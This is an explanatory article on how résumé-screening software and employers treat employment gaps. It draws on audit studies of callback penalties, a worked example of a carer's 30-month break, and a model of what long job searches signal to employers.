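# How learned hiring models treat résumé gaps and career interruptions

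## Résumé gaps and how screening software meets them

A résumé gap is a period on a résumé with no listed job. Its causes include redundancy, childbirth, illness, a return to study, a prison sentence and a slow search for a new job. Employers have long asked about gaps at interview, and many mark applicants down for them. Software now does much of the first sorting, so a gap can count against an applicant before anyone opens the application. A screener is any software that filters, scores, ranks or summarises applications before a person decides.

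A career interruption, or break, is a period out of work, whatever the reason. A résumé gap is a period with no work listed on the résumé. Either can occur without the other. Someone who lists a little freelance work during a year of illness shows no gap, while someone who leaves out an irrelevant job shows a gap despite having worked throughout.

### Kinds of gap and their reasons

An applicant may be out of work when they apply, or may have a past gap between two jobs. The difference matters to an employer who worries about rusty skills, because an applicant with a past gap has since found a job and has a recent work record.

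A gap is explained if the application gives a reason for it, and unexplained if the application shows only the break in dates. LinkedIn added a career-break entry to its profiles in March 2022 (Ascott, 2022, *How LinkedIn Is Working To De-stigmatize Career Breaks*). According to MediaNews4U, the entry offers 13 kinds of break, including caregiving and health. A recruiter told the Associated Press that some people write "career break" or "family responsibility" on their résumés (ABC News, 2026, *Questions about resume gaps are expected*).

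In a 2025 survey by the résumé company MyPerfectResume, nearly two-thirds of people with gaps did not mention them on the application and discussed them only if the hiring manager asked, Fast Company Middle East reported. One in five addressed the gap directly, and 4% lied about it. Their silence is understandable, because explaining a gap can mean disclosing depression or a prison term to a stranger who is deciding whether to reply.

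In a LinkedIn survey of January 2022, the reasons women most often gave for a career break were parental leave (22%), medical leave (17%) and mental health (14%). *Career Gaps Are Common; Employers Know It* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) notes that layoffs, career changes and a return to school were also common reasons in the MyPerfectResume survey. In *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, Fuller, Raman and colleagues add difficult pregnancies, a spouse's illness and moves for a military partner's new posting.

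### How common gaps are

Escalera (2025), in *LiveCareer Data From Over 27M Resumes Reveals Growing Trend in Employment Gaps*, counted gaps on more than 27 million American résumés from one online résumé builder. In 2025, 25% had a gap of at least twelve months, up from 19% in 2020. The share with no gap fell from 57% to 48%. Detyna, in *Mind the Gap*, gives equivalent figures for nearly 19 million British CVs and compares them with those for four other European countries.

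| Country | No gap | Gap of 6 months or more | Gap of 12 months or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 50.9% | 31.7% | 24% |
| Spain | 49.4% | 37% | 29.7% |
| Germany | 46.3% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Italy | 49.5% | 39.1% | 32.3% |
| France | 39.2% | 47.8% | 39.5% |

Most people who use a résumé builder are looking for work, so these shares are probably higher than those for the whole workforce. In LinkedIn's survey of 22,995 workers around the world, an even larger share, 62%, had taken a career break. That figure covers breaks at any point in a person's working life, and it can include parental or medical leave from a job the person kept, which leaves no gap on a résumé.

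In the LinkedIn survey, 64% of women had taken a career break, only slightly more than the share of workers in general. The length of breaks and the reasons for them differ far more between women and men. The World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025), which draws on LinkedIn research, reports that breaks average 19.6 months for women and 13.9 for men, and that women are 55.2% more likely to take one. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who's most likely to take a career break?*, the most common reason among American women is full-time parenting, with a median length of more than three years, while men's breaks typically last less than a year. The Becker's figures come from LinkedIn profiles, so they include only the breaks that people chose to display.

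The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Market Experience, Education, Partner Status, and Health for Those Born 1980-1984* (2026) follows about 9,000 Americans from their teens. Between the ages of 30 and 38, women spent 22% of weeks neither working nor looking for work, and men 11%, or about two years against one. The difference in employment between men and women was larger among people with less education. From 18 to 38, women with at least a bachelor's degree were in work for 82% of weeks and men for 85%, while among those who had not finished high school the figures were 41% and 64%. A penalty on long gaps will therefore tend to fall harder on women, especially in jobs that need no degree. This makes a gap a possible proxy, meaning a feature that carries information about a protected trait such as sex, age or disability.

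### A 30-month break meets the parser

Helen Marsh is an invented candidate. She worked in payroll from September 2012, as a clerk and then as a supervisor, until the end of March 2022, when she left to care for her father after his stroke. On 1 October 2024 she became a payroll supervisor at another firm, where she still works. In December 2026 she applies for a post as payroll manager. Her résumé shows a past gap of 30 months, which she explains in one line: "Full-time care of a parent, April 2022 to September 2024".

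A candidate's application arrives in an applicant tracking system, which the employer uses to store applications and move them through the hiring process. A parser then extracts the employer, job title, start date and end date into separate fields. Software can calculate a gap by subtracting the end date of one job from the start date of the next, so any error in those dates affects every later stage that uses the result.

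Suppose Marsh had written only years, with her old job ending in "2022" and her new one starting in "2024". The parser has to supply the missing months. If it dates the end of the old job to December and the start of the new one to January, her gap is 12 months. If it uses January for the end and December for the start, the gap is 34 months, and if it uses January for both, the gap is 23.

The same shortcut can create a gap where none existed. A man who left one job in December 2019 and began another in January 2020 might write "2015–2019" and "2020–2024". A parser that fills in January for every missing month will end his first job in January 2019 and record eleven empty months. If the parser misses a job listed in a second column, that period looks like time out of work, and if it fails to recognise "to date" as an end date, a person in work can appear unemployed. Marsh's line about her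 father names no employer, so the parser may discard it and leave her gap unexplained.

### The knock-out filter

A knock-out filter may come next. This is a fixed rule, written by people, that rejects an application on one feature alone. A typical rule would reject anyone whose longest gap exceeds six months. Marsh exceeds that limit by two years, so she is rejected regardless of her payroll experience. She would pass if the rule instead counted months since the last job, because she is currently employed. Unless someone adds a time limit, the longest-gap rule will still reject her in 2036.

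A person chose the feature and threshold in such a rule rather than learning them from data, and the rule can be switched off in the settings. A model that has learned to penalize gaps from past hiring decisions has no single line that can be deleted to remove the penalty.

The best-known figures on these filters come from *Hidden Workers*, which reports an online survey of 2,275 executives in January and February 2020. The executives, about 750 each in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, all worked at organisations with at least 50 employees. The survey asked whether the organisation's recruitment management system, software that scores and sorts applicants, used each of a list of criteria "to rank or filter out prospective candidates". One criterion was "Employment gaps in resume (e.g., 7-month period without work)". For middle-skills jobs, 48% said the system filtered on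 it. Fuller and colleagues write that when an applicant has a gap of more than six months, "the resume is automatically screened out".

People often quote the finding too broadly. Fuller himself told the Harvard Gazette's *Answer to U.S. labor shortage?* that "Half the companies in the United States" exclude applicants who have been out of work for the last six months or have a longer gap in their history. The survey covered three countries, and only employers that used a recruitment management system to rank or filter candidates were asked about gaps. About 63% of the sample had such a system, and 94% of those used it this way for middle-skills jobs. Multiplied by the share that filtered on gaps, these figures suggest that about 28% of all employers surveyed did so for those jobs. The survey's criterion also set no six-month threshold and did not distinguish being out of work now from past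 gaps. The respondents were chief executives and heads of human resources, who may not know exactly how their software is configured.

Newer counts of gap filters are hard to find. The closest evidence is a question about attitudes in LinkedIn's 2022 survey, where 20% of some 4,000 hiring managers said they would refuse any applicant with a job gap (WorkLife, 2022). In Italy, where only half of workers have an unbroken CV, more than one company has had to revise its algorithm for selecting résumés, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The 48% figure predates the pandemic, so it is not a current rate, and practice may well have softened since early 2020.

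### Learned rankings and language-model scores

If Marsh gets past the filter, or the employer has none, a ranking model may score her against the other applicants. Such a model learns from past cases, such as which applicants the firm interviewed or hired, and uses them to score each new application. The gap can affect the score directly, through a feature such as "longest period without work", or indirectly, through years of experience. It can also count twice. Marsh has worked for 11 years and 9 months since September 2012, while someone with no break would have worked for 14 years and 3 months. A model that favors experience already gives her a lower score because of the missing 30 months, and a separate feature for gaps lowers it again.

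A low rank is less visible than a rejection. If 400 people apply and the recruiter opens only the top 40 résumés, Marsh, in 60th place, loses the job without anyone turning her down. If an error in her dates lowered her rank, the recruiter would probably not notice, because the recruiter sees the order of the list but seldom the inputs behind it.

A large language model works directly from the text of the résumé, along with the job description and an instruction, and returns a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a short summary. Unlike a knock-out filter, it can take account of Marsh's line about her father. It can also get the dates wrong, and if the instruction omits today's date, it may misjudge how long she has been back at work. A summary such as "Experienced payroll supervisor with a two-and-a-half-year employment gap" is accurate, but it gives half the sentence to the break and omits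 the reason, so the gap looks unexplained to a recruiter who reads only the summary.

### The recruiter

Unlike the earlier screening stages, a recruiter can ask an applicant about a gap. Monique Di Liberto, whose case the Associated Press described in June 2026, looked for office work after 17 years as a full-time parent and was repeatedly told she was not qualified. One interviewer invited her in because her résumé was unlike any other they had seen. Di Liberto proposed a 30-day trial, got the job, and over the next decade rose to head of client services at an AI company. A six-month filter would have removed her application before that interviewer saw it. One success is little evidence of how recruiters usually treat gaps, and managers' survey answers may not match their behaviour. Researchers test behaviour with audit studies, in which they send employers fictitious applications with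 randomly varied features and count the callbacks. A callback is a positive reply from an employer, usually an invitation to interview.

### How many employers screen with AI

Estimates of how many employers screen résumés with AI vary widely, mostly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. SHRM, the American human-resources association, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% had AI somewhere in their human-resources function and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with 5,000 or more employees, 60% had AI somewhere in human resources. Recruiting includes job advertisements and interview scheduling as well as résumés. In SHRM's 2025 survey, as summarised by Stealth Agents, 44% of the organisations that recruited with AI used it to screen résumés. Multiplying the 27% by the 44% suggests that roughly one organisation in eight screens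 résumés with AI, though the two figures come from different survey years.

Résumé companies report much higher AI use. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports that 73% of 1,000 American human-resources employees surveyed that March used AI in hiring decisions. In a Resume Genius survey, 87% of hiring managers used AI in at least one part of recruitment, most commonly to screen applications, according to O'Bannon's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026). The wording of the question matters a great deal. In a CV-Library survey of nearly 500 British recruiters, 83% used AI to make hiring faster or more efficient, but only 21% used it to screen CVs, according to Onrec's *AI CV screening risks keeping women out of the workplace* (2026).

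The lower figures are the better guide to the share of employers that use AI to screen résumés. The share of applications screened this way is probably higher, because large employers use AI more and receive more applications. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before human review, according to WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026). Another employer survey, covered by HR Dive, found that only 26% require human oversight for every rejection.

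## How employers respond to gaps in audit studies

A hiring model that penalizes résumé gaps may be reproducing employers' behavior, or it may penalize gaps more than employers do. Audit studies help builders tell which, because they measure how employers respond when they do not know they are being studied. Researchers send employers fictitious résumés that match in skills, education and experience, and randomly assign gaps to some of them, so any difference in callbacks beyond chance comes from the gap. Records of real job seekers are harder to interpret because people who have been out of work for a year may also differ from other applicants in ways that employers notice but researchers do not.

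An employer's reply reflects its whole hiring process, including its software. The researcher gets no answer whether a knock-out filter rejected the application or a recruiter read the résumé and moved on, so the baseline may already include the effects of automated screening. Callback rates also depend on the jobs and on what the researcher counts as a positive reply, so the difference between a rate of 4% in one experiment and 35% in another means little by itself. The useful comparisons are between applicants in the same experiment.

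### Length of unemployment

For *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (2012), Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo sent about 12,000 résumés to roughly 3,000 online vacancies in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. The jobs were in sales, customer service, administration and clerical work. Some applicants had a job, and the rest had been unemployed for 1 to 36 months. The callback rate fell from about 7% after one month to about 4% after eight, a drop of roughly 45%, and then stayed level. For comparison, Kroft and colleagues cite Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, in which applicants with Black-sounding names received 33% fewer callbacks than those with white-sounding names.

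Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2018), in *Whom Do Employers Want?*, found no such early fall. Between March and August 2017 they sent 8,488 résumés to 2,122 vacancies for office jobs in eight American cities. All the applicants had women's names and a bachelor's degree, and their ages ran from 22 to 61. The callback rate was 11.0% for applicants who had just left a job, 11.8% after 4 weeks out of work, 12.3% after 12 weeks, 11.9% after 24 weeks and 9.1% after 52 weeks. (The paper's introduction gives 11.6% for 24 weeks, which is closer to the average for all the shorter spells.) A year out of work cut callbacks by between a fifth and a quarter, but half a year had no measurable effect.

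Sampling error probably doesn't explain the conflict. Given the standard errors that Farber and colleagues report, their study could have missed a fall of about 15% over the first 24 weeks, but probably not one as steep as Kroft's.

Other experiments also disagree. Farber and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, report that Ghayad (2014) found callbacks fell mainly in the first six months of unemployment, while Nunley and colleagues (2017) found that length of unemployment had no effect among young graduates. In *Facilitating return to the labour market with a novel CV format intervention*, Nicks, Hardy and colleagues (2021) review earlier studies and report that nine months of current unemployment lowered callbacks by about 20% in a large Swedish experiment by Eriksson and Rooth (2014). They also describe a small Swiss experiment by Oberholzer-Gee (2008), in which women unemployed for under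 six months did better than women in work, and women unemployed for two and a half years did far worse.

| Experiment | Applicants and jobs | Callbacks as unemployment lengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Kroft and colleagues | United States; about 12,000 applications; ages 21 to 33; sales, service and office jobs; 1 to 36 months | Down 45% by month eight, then level |
| Ghayad | United States; younger applicants with varied education | Down, mostly in the first six months |
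| Nunley and colleagues | United States; young college graduates; spells of up to 12 months | No effect |
| Farber and colleagues | United States; 8,488 applications; women graduates aged 22 to 61; office jobs; 0 to 52 weeks | Level to 24 weeks, lower at 52 |
| Eriksson and Rooth | Sweden; 8,466 applications to 3,786 employers; jobs at several skill levels | No effect below six months, about 20% lower at nine; no effect in high-skilled jobs |
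| Oberholzer-Gee | Switzerland; 628 applications; women only | Higher than for employed applicants below six months, far lower at 30 |

Farber and colleagues wanted to explain why their results differed from Kroft's. They had already run a similar experiment between 2012 and 2014, which also found no effect of the length of unemployment. They had compared that experiment with Kroft's on the definition of a callback, the type of job, the applicants' education and the choice of cities. Age was the main difference they could not rule out, because Kroft's applicants were 21 to 33 and theirs had been 35 to 58. Age was a plausible explanation because an employer knows little about a 23-year-old, so a few months out of work might count for more than they would in a thirty-year career.

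The 2017 experiment covered both age ranges and did not support the age explanation. Among applicants aged 22 and 23, the callback rate rose from 6.5% for those just out of a job to 14.4% for those with 24 weeks of unemployment, then fell to 5.6% at 52 weeks. Among those aged 27 to 52, it fell only from 12.3% to 11.7% over the first 24 weeks and was 10.1% after a year. No age group showed the steady early decline that Kroft had found. Farber and colleagues conclude that the contrast "remains a puzzle".

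Local economic conditions do not explain the disagreement between the studies either. Kroft and colleagues found that callbacks fell more steeply the longer applicants had been unemployed in cities where workers were scarce, perhaps because employers there are more likely to blame the applicant for being out of work. The effect should therefore have been stronger in Farber's eight cities in 2017, when unemployment was well below its 2012 level, but callbacks still did not fall in the first 24 weeks.

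*Unemployment, Inactivity, and Hiring Chances* (D'hert, Baert and Lippens, 2024) provides the best overall estimate, pooling nearly 67,000 fictitious applications from seven countries. Compared with employed applicants, those who had been unemployed for 13 to 18 months received 21% fewer callbacks (95% interval 6% to 34%), and those unemployed for 19 to 36 months received 27% fewer (10% to 41%). Both estimates account for differences between the experiments, such as region, year and applicants' age, but they are imprecise.

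Applicants unemployed for up to six months received slightly more callbacks than employed ones. The raw advantage was 8%, which could be due to chance, but it rose to 17% after D'hert and colleagues adjusted for differences between studies and removed outliers. They suggest that employers value applicants who can start immediately. Across all lengths of unemployment, callbacks fell by an average of only 7% or 8%, because the small gain for short spells partly offset the substantial loss for long ones.

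In the pooled data, too, the penalty for longer gaps looked steeper where unemployment was low, but the pattern disappeared without the outliers. The study has since appeared in *Socio-Economic Review*. Ghent University's *Unemployment, inactivity, and hiring chances* (2026) puts the start of a significant penalty at about twelve months. The early fall that Kroft found is therefore the exception, though nobody has shown why it should be discounted.

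### Gaps that have ended

Most of these applicants were out of work when they applied. Helen Marsh, the payroll supervisor with a 30-month break, has been back at work for more than two years, and the evidence on past gaps is more favourable to her. D'hert and colleagues found seven studies that tested a period of unemployment followed by a job. The field experiments, in which employers received applications they believed were real, showed no effect, while the laboratory experiments all showed a penalty.

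D’hert and colleagues think that people in the laboratory guessed the study was about past unemployment and so gave it more weight. If they are right, a recruiter may hold an old gap against an applicant if someone points it out, but would overlook it in an ordinary pile of résumés. That would also be a reason to distrust surveys that ask managers directly about gaps.

Having a job when applying does not always help. Farber and colleagues gave two-thirds of their applicants an interim job that began the month they applied. Applicants with no job had a callback rate of 12.6%, compared with 10.8% for those with an interim office job and 10.2% for those with an interim job in a shop or restaurant. The difference appeared only in applications for more skilled posts, such as executive assistant and office manager. Employers may expect someone who has a job to be harder or more expensive to recruit.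 Marsh's position is different because she has held her present job for two years and it matches her career.

The interim jobs also make Farber's callback rates by gap length harder to interpret. Each rate averages applicants who were still out of work with a larger number who had just ended their gap by taking an interim job. If employers care less about a gap that has ended, this averaging could hide part of the effect of a long gap.

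### The reason for the break

The sociologist Kate Weisshaar tested whether employers care why someone stopped working. In 2015 and 2016 she applied to 3,374 vacancies in five professional occupations across 50 American cities. All the applicants were parents: some had worked without a break, some had been laid off from their last job, and some had left a job to look after their children. The last two groups had both been out of work for 18 months, and their résumés were otherwise equivalent.

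| Callback rate | Employed | Laid off | At home with children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers | 15.3% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Fathers | 14.6% | 8.8% | 5.4% |

Mothers and fathers who had been laid off received over a third fewer callbacks than employed parents, and those who had been at home with children received about two-thirds fewer. Weisshaar also ran a survey in which respondents compared an employed applicant with one who had been out of work. Respondents rated both groups with a break as less capable than employed applicants. They also judged stay-at-home parents less reliable, less deserving of a job and much less committed than laid-off applicants.

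Ten years later, recruiters in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, judged unemployment more harshly than caregiving, reversing the earlier order. For *Couldn't Care Less?*, D'hert, El Haj and Baert (2025) asked 260 recruiters to each read short profiles of five candidates and rate from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that each candidate should get an interview. A break of less than a year to care for someone lowered the rating by 0.79 points compared with continuous employment, while unemployment of the same length lowered it by 1.75 points. A break of one to three years lowered the rating by a further half a point, and one of more than three years by 0.9.

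The profiles covered five kinds of care: looking after a sick child, a parent, or a partner; fostering; and full-time parenting. Interview ratings did not differ reliably between these kinds of care, or between men and women. On these figures, someone who had spent one to three years caring for a parent, as Marsh did, would score about 1.3 points below a candidate with no break, and someone unemployed for as long would score about 2.3 points below. Recruiters saw people who had looked after their own children as less committed and less available than other carers, but this did not further lower those candidates' interview ratings.

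D'hert and colleagues report the two penalties as 7.9 and 17.5 percentage points and interpret them as changes in the chance of an interview. These figures are not comparable with Weisshaar's callback rates because they come from ratings on a scale of agreement. A recruiter who moves from 7 to 6 on that scale has not turned anyone down, but the same small doubt could be decisive for an employer with a hundred applications and time for five interviews. The Flemish recruiters could recommend as many candidates as they liked and were told that every candidate met the formal requirements.

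Recruiters may also treat carers less favourably when hiring than their answers in a study suggest. D'hert and colleagues checked for this by excluding the recruiters who scored highest on a test of giving socially acceptable answers, and by asking how other recruiters would rate the same candidates. Neither check changed the results much, but they still caution that their ratings may not carry over fully to real recruitment.

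The use of ratings cannot explain the whole reversal, however, because Weisshaar's survey respondents also gave ratings, and their views of the two groups matched her callbacks. The setting may matter more. Her jobs were all professional ones in the United States, while the Flemish occupations ranged from kitchen worker and truck driver to nurse and software developer. The applications also described the gaps differently. Weisshaar's unemployed applicants had been laid off, so employers had a reason for the gap that didn't reflect badly on them, and her stay-at-home parents had quit. The Flemish profiles listed "unemployment" without a cause, so recruiters could more easily blame the candidate. This difference could have pushed the two results in opposite directions, but neither experiment tested the effect of the wording.

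A third experiment, reported in *Perceptions of pandemic resume gaps* (Bateson, 2023), found no clear order among the reasons for a gap. In July 2021, Bateson asked 974 American adults to choose one of three fictional applicants for a job as a restaurant server, then one of three for a job as a hotel clerk. They chose 38.5% of the applicants who had worked throughout the pandemic, compared with 31.2% of those who had been out of work throughout, 32.0% of those whose employers had repeatedly laid them off and rehired them, and 31.5% of those who had stopped work to supervise their children's online schooling. Results were broadly similar among the 46% of respondents who had taken part in hiring someone. Because respondents were members of the public making a hypothetical choice, the figures are weak evidence about callbacks. They do show that people counted a gap against applicants even when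 its cause was as widely shared as the pandemic.

Weisshaar's callbacks are the stronger evidence of what happens to an actual application, although they are a decade old and come from one country and one class of job. The Flemish ratings are recent and cover far more kinds of care, but they measure opinions.

### Training, illness and prison

D'hert, Lippens and Baert (2024), in *Not a Lucky Break?*, compared a wider set of reasons for gaps. They asked 163 Flemish recruiters to rate five candidates each, all out of work for 1 to 36 months. Candidates who had spent the time in education or training scored about 1.5 points higher than unemployed ones on the ten-point interview scale, and carers scored about 1 point higher. People who had been ill scored about the same as the unemployed, and people who had given up looking for work scored 1.2 points lower. Each additional year out of work lowered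 the score by about two-thirds of a point on average, though a longer break for training did not lower it.

Men fared somewhat worse than women in this experiment, with hiring ratings about a third of a point lower. The 2025 Flemish experiment found no such difference, and mothers and fathers had similar callback rates in Weisshaar's study. There is therefore no consistent sign that employers penalize one sex more than the other for a break.

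The journal version, Ghent University's *Not a Lucky Break?* (2026), helps explain how recruiters respond to illness. It reports that they saw people returning after illness as motivated but had concerns about their health. The experiment included no candidate who had worked without a break, so it cannot show how much an illness disadvantages someone compared with never having stopped work. It also measured ratings, and it assumed that the candidate had disclosed the illness.

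None of these experiments tested a prison sentence, and the figures for unemployment cannot be used to estimate its effect. When D'hert and colleagues pooled the evidence on unemployment, they excluded studies of people with a criminal record, whom they considered a different group. They also excluded people with long-term illness because employers would be reacting mainly to the person's health and much less to the time away from work. The same reasoning applies to prison, since an employer who learns of a sentence responds to the conviction as well as the gap. If the applicant doesn't mention the sentence, the employer sees an ordinary unexplained gap, and the evidence on those gaps applies.

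### Explaining the gap, or leaving out the dates

Applicants are often advised to give the reason for a gap. A British trial tested that advice and a résumé format that hides gaps. Nicks and colleagues at the Behavioural Insights Team wrote the full report. *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, by Kristal, Nicks and colleagues, reanalyses the trial and adds online experiments.

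Between October 2019 and March 2020 the researchers applied for 9,022 vacancies in eight roles, from warehouse operative to finance manager. They sent each employer a single application. Many audit studies send several to the same vacancy, which makes the fictitious applicants compete with one another and can exaggerate the differences between them. The applicant was always "Sarah Smith", a mother with nine years' experience in two jobs. Chance decided which of four versions of her application an employer received:

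- The no-gap version showed her as still employed.
- The unexplained version showed that her last job had ended two and a half years earlier.
- The explained version showed the same gap and added that she had left to look after her children.
- The years version replaced the dates of each job with its length, such as "4 years", so that no gap was visible.

Explaining the gap made no difference to callback rates, which were about 33% with or without an explanation and within 0.1 percentage points of each other. Nicks and colleagues note that human-resources professionals say they prefer an explanation, but employers in the trial did not act on any such preference. The explanation seemed to help in part-time roles and hurt slightly in full-time ones, but with so many subgroups compared, both differences could easily be due to chance.

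Other explanations could still matter, because the result concerns only one reason, childcare, given by a woman who was still out of work. In Weisshaar's experiment and the Flemish ones, every candidate with a break gave a reason, so the experiments compare one reason with another but cannot show whether giving a reason is better than giving none. An employer who sees an unexplained gap will probably imagine a cause, so whether the true reason helps may depend on what the employer would otherwise have assumed.

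The years version had the highest callback rate, 4.8 percentage points (about 15%) above the unexplained version, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The cover letters also differed between some versions, which Kristal and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. But neither the years letter nor the unexplained letter mentioned Smith's current employment, so the comparison between those two is sound.

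The trial gives good evidence that the years format helps applicants with a gap, but only weak evidence that it helps everyone. Résumés in the years format did better than résumés with no gap by just under 3 points. Kristal and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.038, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time if the two formats were equally good. Nicks and colleagues, using slightly different controls, obtained a p-value of 0.051, which rose to 0.102 after they corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

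Online experiments suggest why listing years of experience instead of employment dates might help applicants. Kristal and colleagues showed working adults in Britain a résumé with ten years' experience and no gap, in one of the two formats. Those who saw the number of years later remembered 9.4 years on average, compared with 8.4 for those who saw dates, and rated the applicant about 2 points higher on a 100-point scale. The advantage was similar for applicants with 5 and 15 years' experience, and did not depend reliably on the applicant's sex. Participants did not find the format easier to read or more novel. It seems to work by making experience more visible, as well as by hiding gaps.

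The gap itself made no significant difference. The no-gap version had a callback rate of 35.0%, against 32.9% for the unexplained gap, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. British employers may still apply a modest penalty, since a rough 95% interval runs from 13% fewer callbacks with the gap to 2% more. That interval excludes the 27% penalty that the pooled studies found for spells of 19 to 36 months.

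Nicks and colleagues suggest that their design may have hidden part of an effect. Smith was applying from Nottingham for jobs elsewhere, and her résumé said that she would move in two weeks. Employers might have doubted that someone still in a job would move on time, which would reduce callbacks for the résumé without a gap. Employers may also expect a break in a mother's career and mind it less. No study has tested either explanation directly.

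Another way of presenting candidates has a smaller effect. In the 2025 Flemish experiment, D'hert and colleagues added a line to some profiles saying that the candidate was flexible or adapted well to change. The line raised the ratings of carers and employed candidates by about the same amount, so the difference between them did not narrow, and it did not raise the ratings of unemployed candidates. A statement that the candidate had few responsibilities outside work did not raise ratings for any group.

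An applicant who uses the years format may have trouble with the software described earlier. The British researchers skipped vacancies whose forms required employment dates, which made up 1% of those they found in a pilot. They did not report how employers' systems handled a résumé without dates. A parser that requires a start and end date for each job could record nothing, and a screener that relies on those fields might then give the applicant no credit for nine years of work. The format could also lose its advantage later if an interviewer asks for the dates and reacts badly to the answer. Kristal and colleagues propose that employers ask every applicant for the number of years worked in each job instead of dates, so applicants would not have to guess which format to use.

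### What a builder may assume about employers

Someone building a hiring model can reasonably expect the employer to have penalized people who had been out of work for a year or more when they applied. A fair central estimate is that they received about a fifth to a quarter fewer callbacks, with a wide margin on either side. The British result suggests that the penalty may be much smaller in some jobs and places.

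A cut-off at six months has far less support. In the pooled experiments, a significant penalty began only at about twelve months, so the filter described in *Hidden Workers*, which rejects everyone with a gap of more than six months, is harsher than the average employer. Kroft's results could support an early penalty but not automatic rejection, because even applicants three years out of work received callbacks at more than half the rate of those one month out.

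The field experiments found that employers respond to a current gap but found no sign that they respond to a past one, so a builder shouldn't assume that employers treat the two alike. A feature such as "longest period without work" gives Marsh, whose gap is in the past, the same value as someone who left work 30 months ago and is still looking. Giving a bonus to anyone who has a job now is also unsafe, because applicants with interim jobs fared poorly in Farber's study.

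No ranking of reasons for a gap is safe to build into a hiring model, because the findings differ across studies. American employers in Weisshaar's study ranked childcare below redundancy in 2015, while Flemish recruiters ranked it above redundancy in 2025. The British trial found no difference between citing childcare and giving no explanation.

Even a well-measured average may not describe a particular employer. In Farber's experiment, employers called back none of the four applicants for 1,601 of the 2,122 vacancies, and some but not all of them for only 484. Only those 484 vacancies directly show employers choosing between candidates for the same job. A model builder who wants to know how one client treats gaps will have to look at that client's own decisions.

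The applicants in an audit study are fictitious, so nobody can observe how well they would have done the job. A screening model that responds to gaps as employers do is therefore not necessarily judging applicants correctly.

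## What a gap says about how well someone will work

An employer might mark an applicant down for a gap because other employers may have rejected the applicant, because the applicant's skills may have faded, or because whatever caused the gap may lead the applicant to leave or be absent again. Each of these is a factual claim that can be true of one applicant but not of another with identical dates.

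The rejection argument holds only if the applicant was looking for work during the gap and the employers who rejected them could tell good workers from poor ones. The skill-loss argument holds only if the job uses skills that fade without practice and the applicant has neither kept them up nor recovered them. The turnover argument holds only if the cause of the gap is more likely to recur in this applicant than to arise for the first time in someone else.

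### Rejection by other employers

Suppose 1,000 people start looking for work in the same month, 600 of them strong candidates and 400 weak. Employers judge imperfectly but better than chance, so each month 25% of the strong candidates still looking find a job, and 15% of the weak ones. After eight months, 60 strong candidates (600 × 0.75⁸) and 109 weak ones (400 × 0.85⁸) are still looking. Strong candidates now make up about 36% of the group, down from 60%, although nobody's ability has changed. An employer who knows only that someone has been searching for eight months should expect less of them than of someone who started last week.

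How much less depends on the job market and on how well employers judge.

| Monthly chance of finding work | Strong candidates left after 8 months | Weak candidates left | Strong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong 25%, weak 15% | 60 | 109 | 36% |
| Both rates halved, as in a weak job market | 206 | 214 | 49% |
| Strong 22%, weak 18%, as when employers judge poorly | 82 | 82 | 50% |

Kroft and colleagues prove the general result that the share of strong candidates among those still looking for work must keep falling as long as strong candidates find work faster than others. They also assume that employers are more willing to hire anyone from a group they believe to be mostly strong. Together, these imply that employers grow warier of everyone who remains as strong candidates leave, so a strong candidate who has had bad luck for six months faces worse odds in the seventh.

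Two other theories also predict that callbacks fall as unemployment lengthens. Skills may fade, or employers may prefer whoever has been out of work for the shortest time. Where workers are scarce, the rejection argument predicts a steeper fall in callbacks, the preference for recent job losers predicts a gentler one, and skill loss predicts no difference. Kroft and colleagues found a steeper fall in such places, which favours the rejection argument, though the pooled experiments did not clearly confirm it.

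Better evidence of sorting comes from real job searches. Mueller and Spinnewijn (2025), in *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment*, used Swedish administrative records and found that most of the fall in job finding as unemployment lengthens is due to selection, meaning that people with better prospects leave first. But people with better prospects aren't necessarily better workers. Cohen, Johnston and Lindner (2023), in *Skill Depreciation during Unemployment*, followed newly unemployed Germans and found little sign that those with higher measured skills left unemployment sooner. People who search for a long time may differ from the rest mainly in location, age or trade. If so, an employer who takes a long search as a sign of low ability is mistaking other employers' preferences for a judgement of the person.

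Rejections also lose their value as evidence when employers all use the same rule. If every employer filtered out anyone who had been out of work for six months, neither strong nor weak candidates would find a job after that point. In the example, the strong share would stay at its six-month level of 41%. Another two years of rejections would add no evidence about a candidate, because no employer would have looked at the application.

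None of this applies to someone who was not looking for work. Helen Marsh spent her 30 months caring for her father. Suppose strong candidates have a 25% chance of finding work each month and others have a 15% chance. An employer who treated her gap as 30 months of failed job search would put the chance that she is a strong candidate at about 3%. But no employer turned her down in that time, so the chance stays at the initial 60%. If she then found her present job within a month of starting to look, it rises to 71%, because strong candidates are more likely to find work quickly. The same reasoning covers full-time study, prison and an illness too serious for job-hunting. When a gap is unexplained, the employer doesn't know whether the person was looking for work, so the estimate falls somewhere between those for a failed search and no search.

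A job search that ended in work is also less damaging than one still going on. Someone who searched for eight months and found work in the ninth has a 48% chance of being strong, against 36% for someone still looking. In the Swedish experiment *Do Employers Use Unemployment as a Sorting Criterion When Hiring?*, Eriksson and Rooth suggest that later work experience cancels the bad impression of an old gap. This is plausible because a new employer can learn far more from someone's two years in a job than from their having been hired for it.

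### How much weight a gap deserves

Even when the inference is sound, a gap is one fact among many on an application. Farber and colleagues give a formula for combining them. They treat each fact as a noisy signal of the applicant's quality, μ, and the employer's best estimate is a weighted average of the signals:

E(μ | s₁, …, sₖ) = (h₁α₁s₁ + … + hₖαₖsₖ) / (h₁ + … + hₖ)

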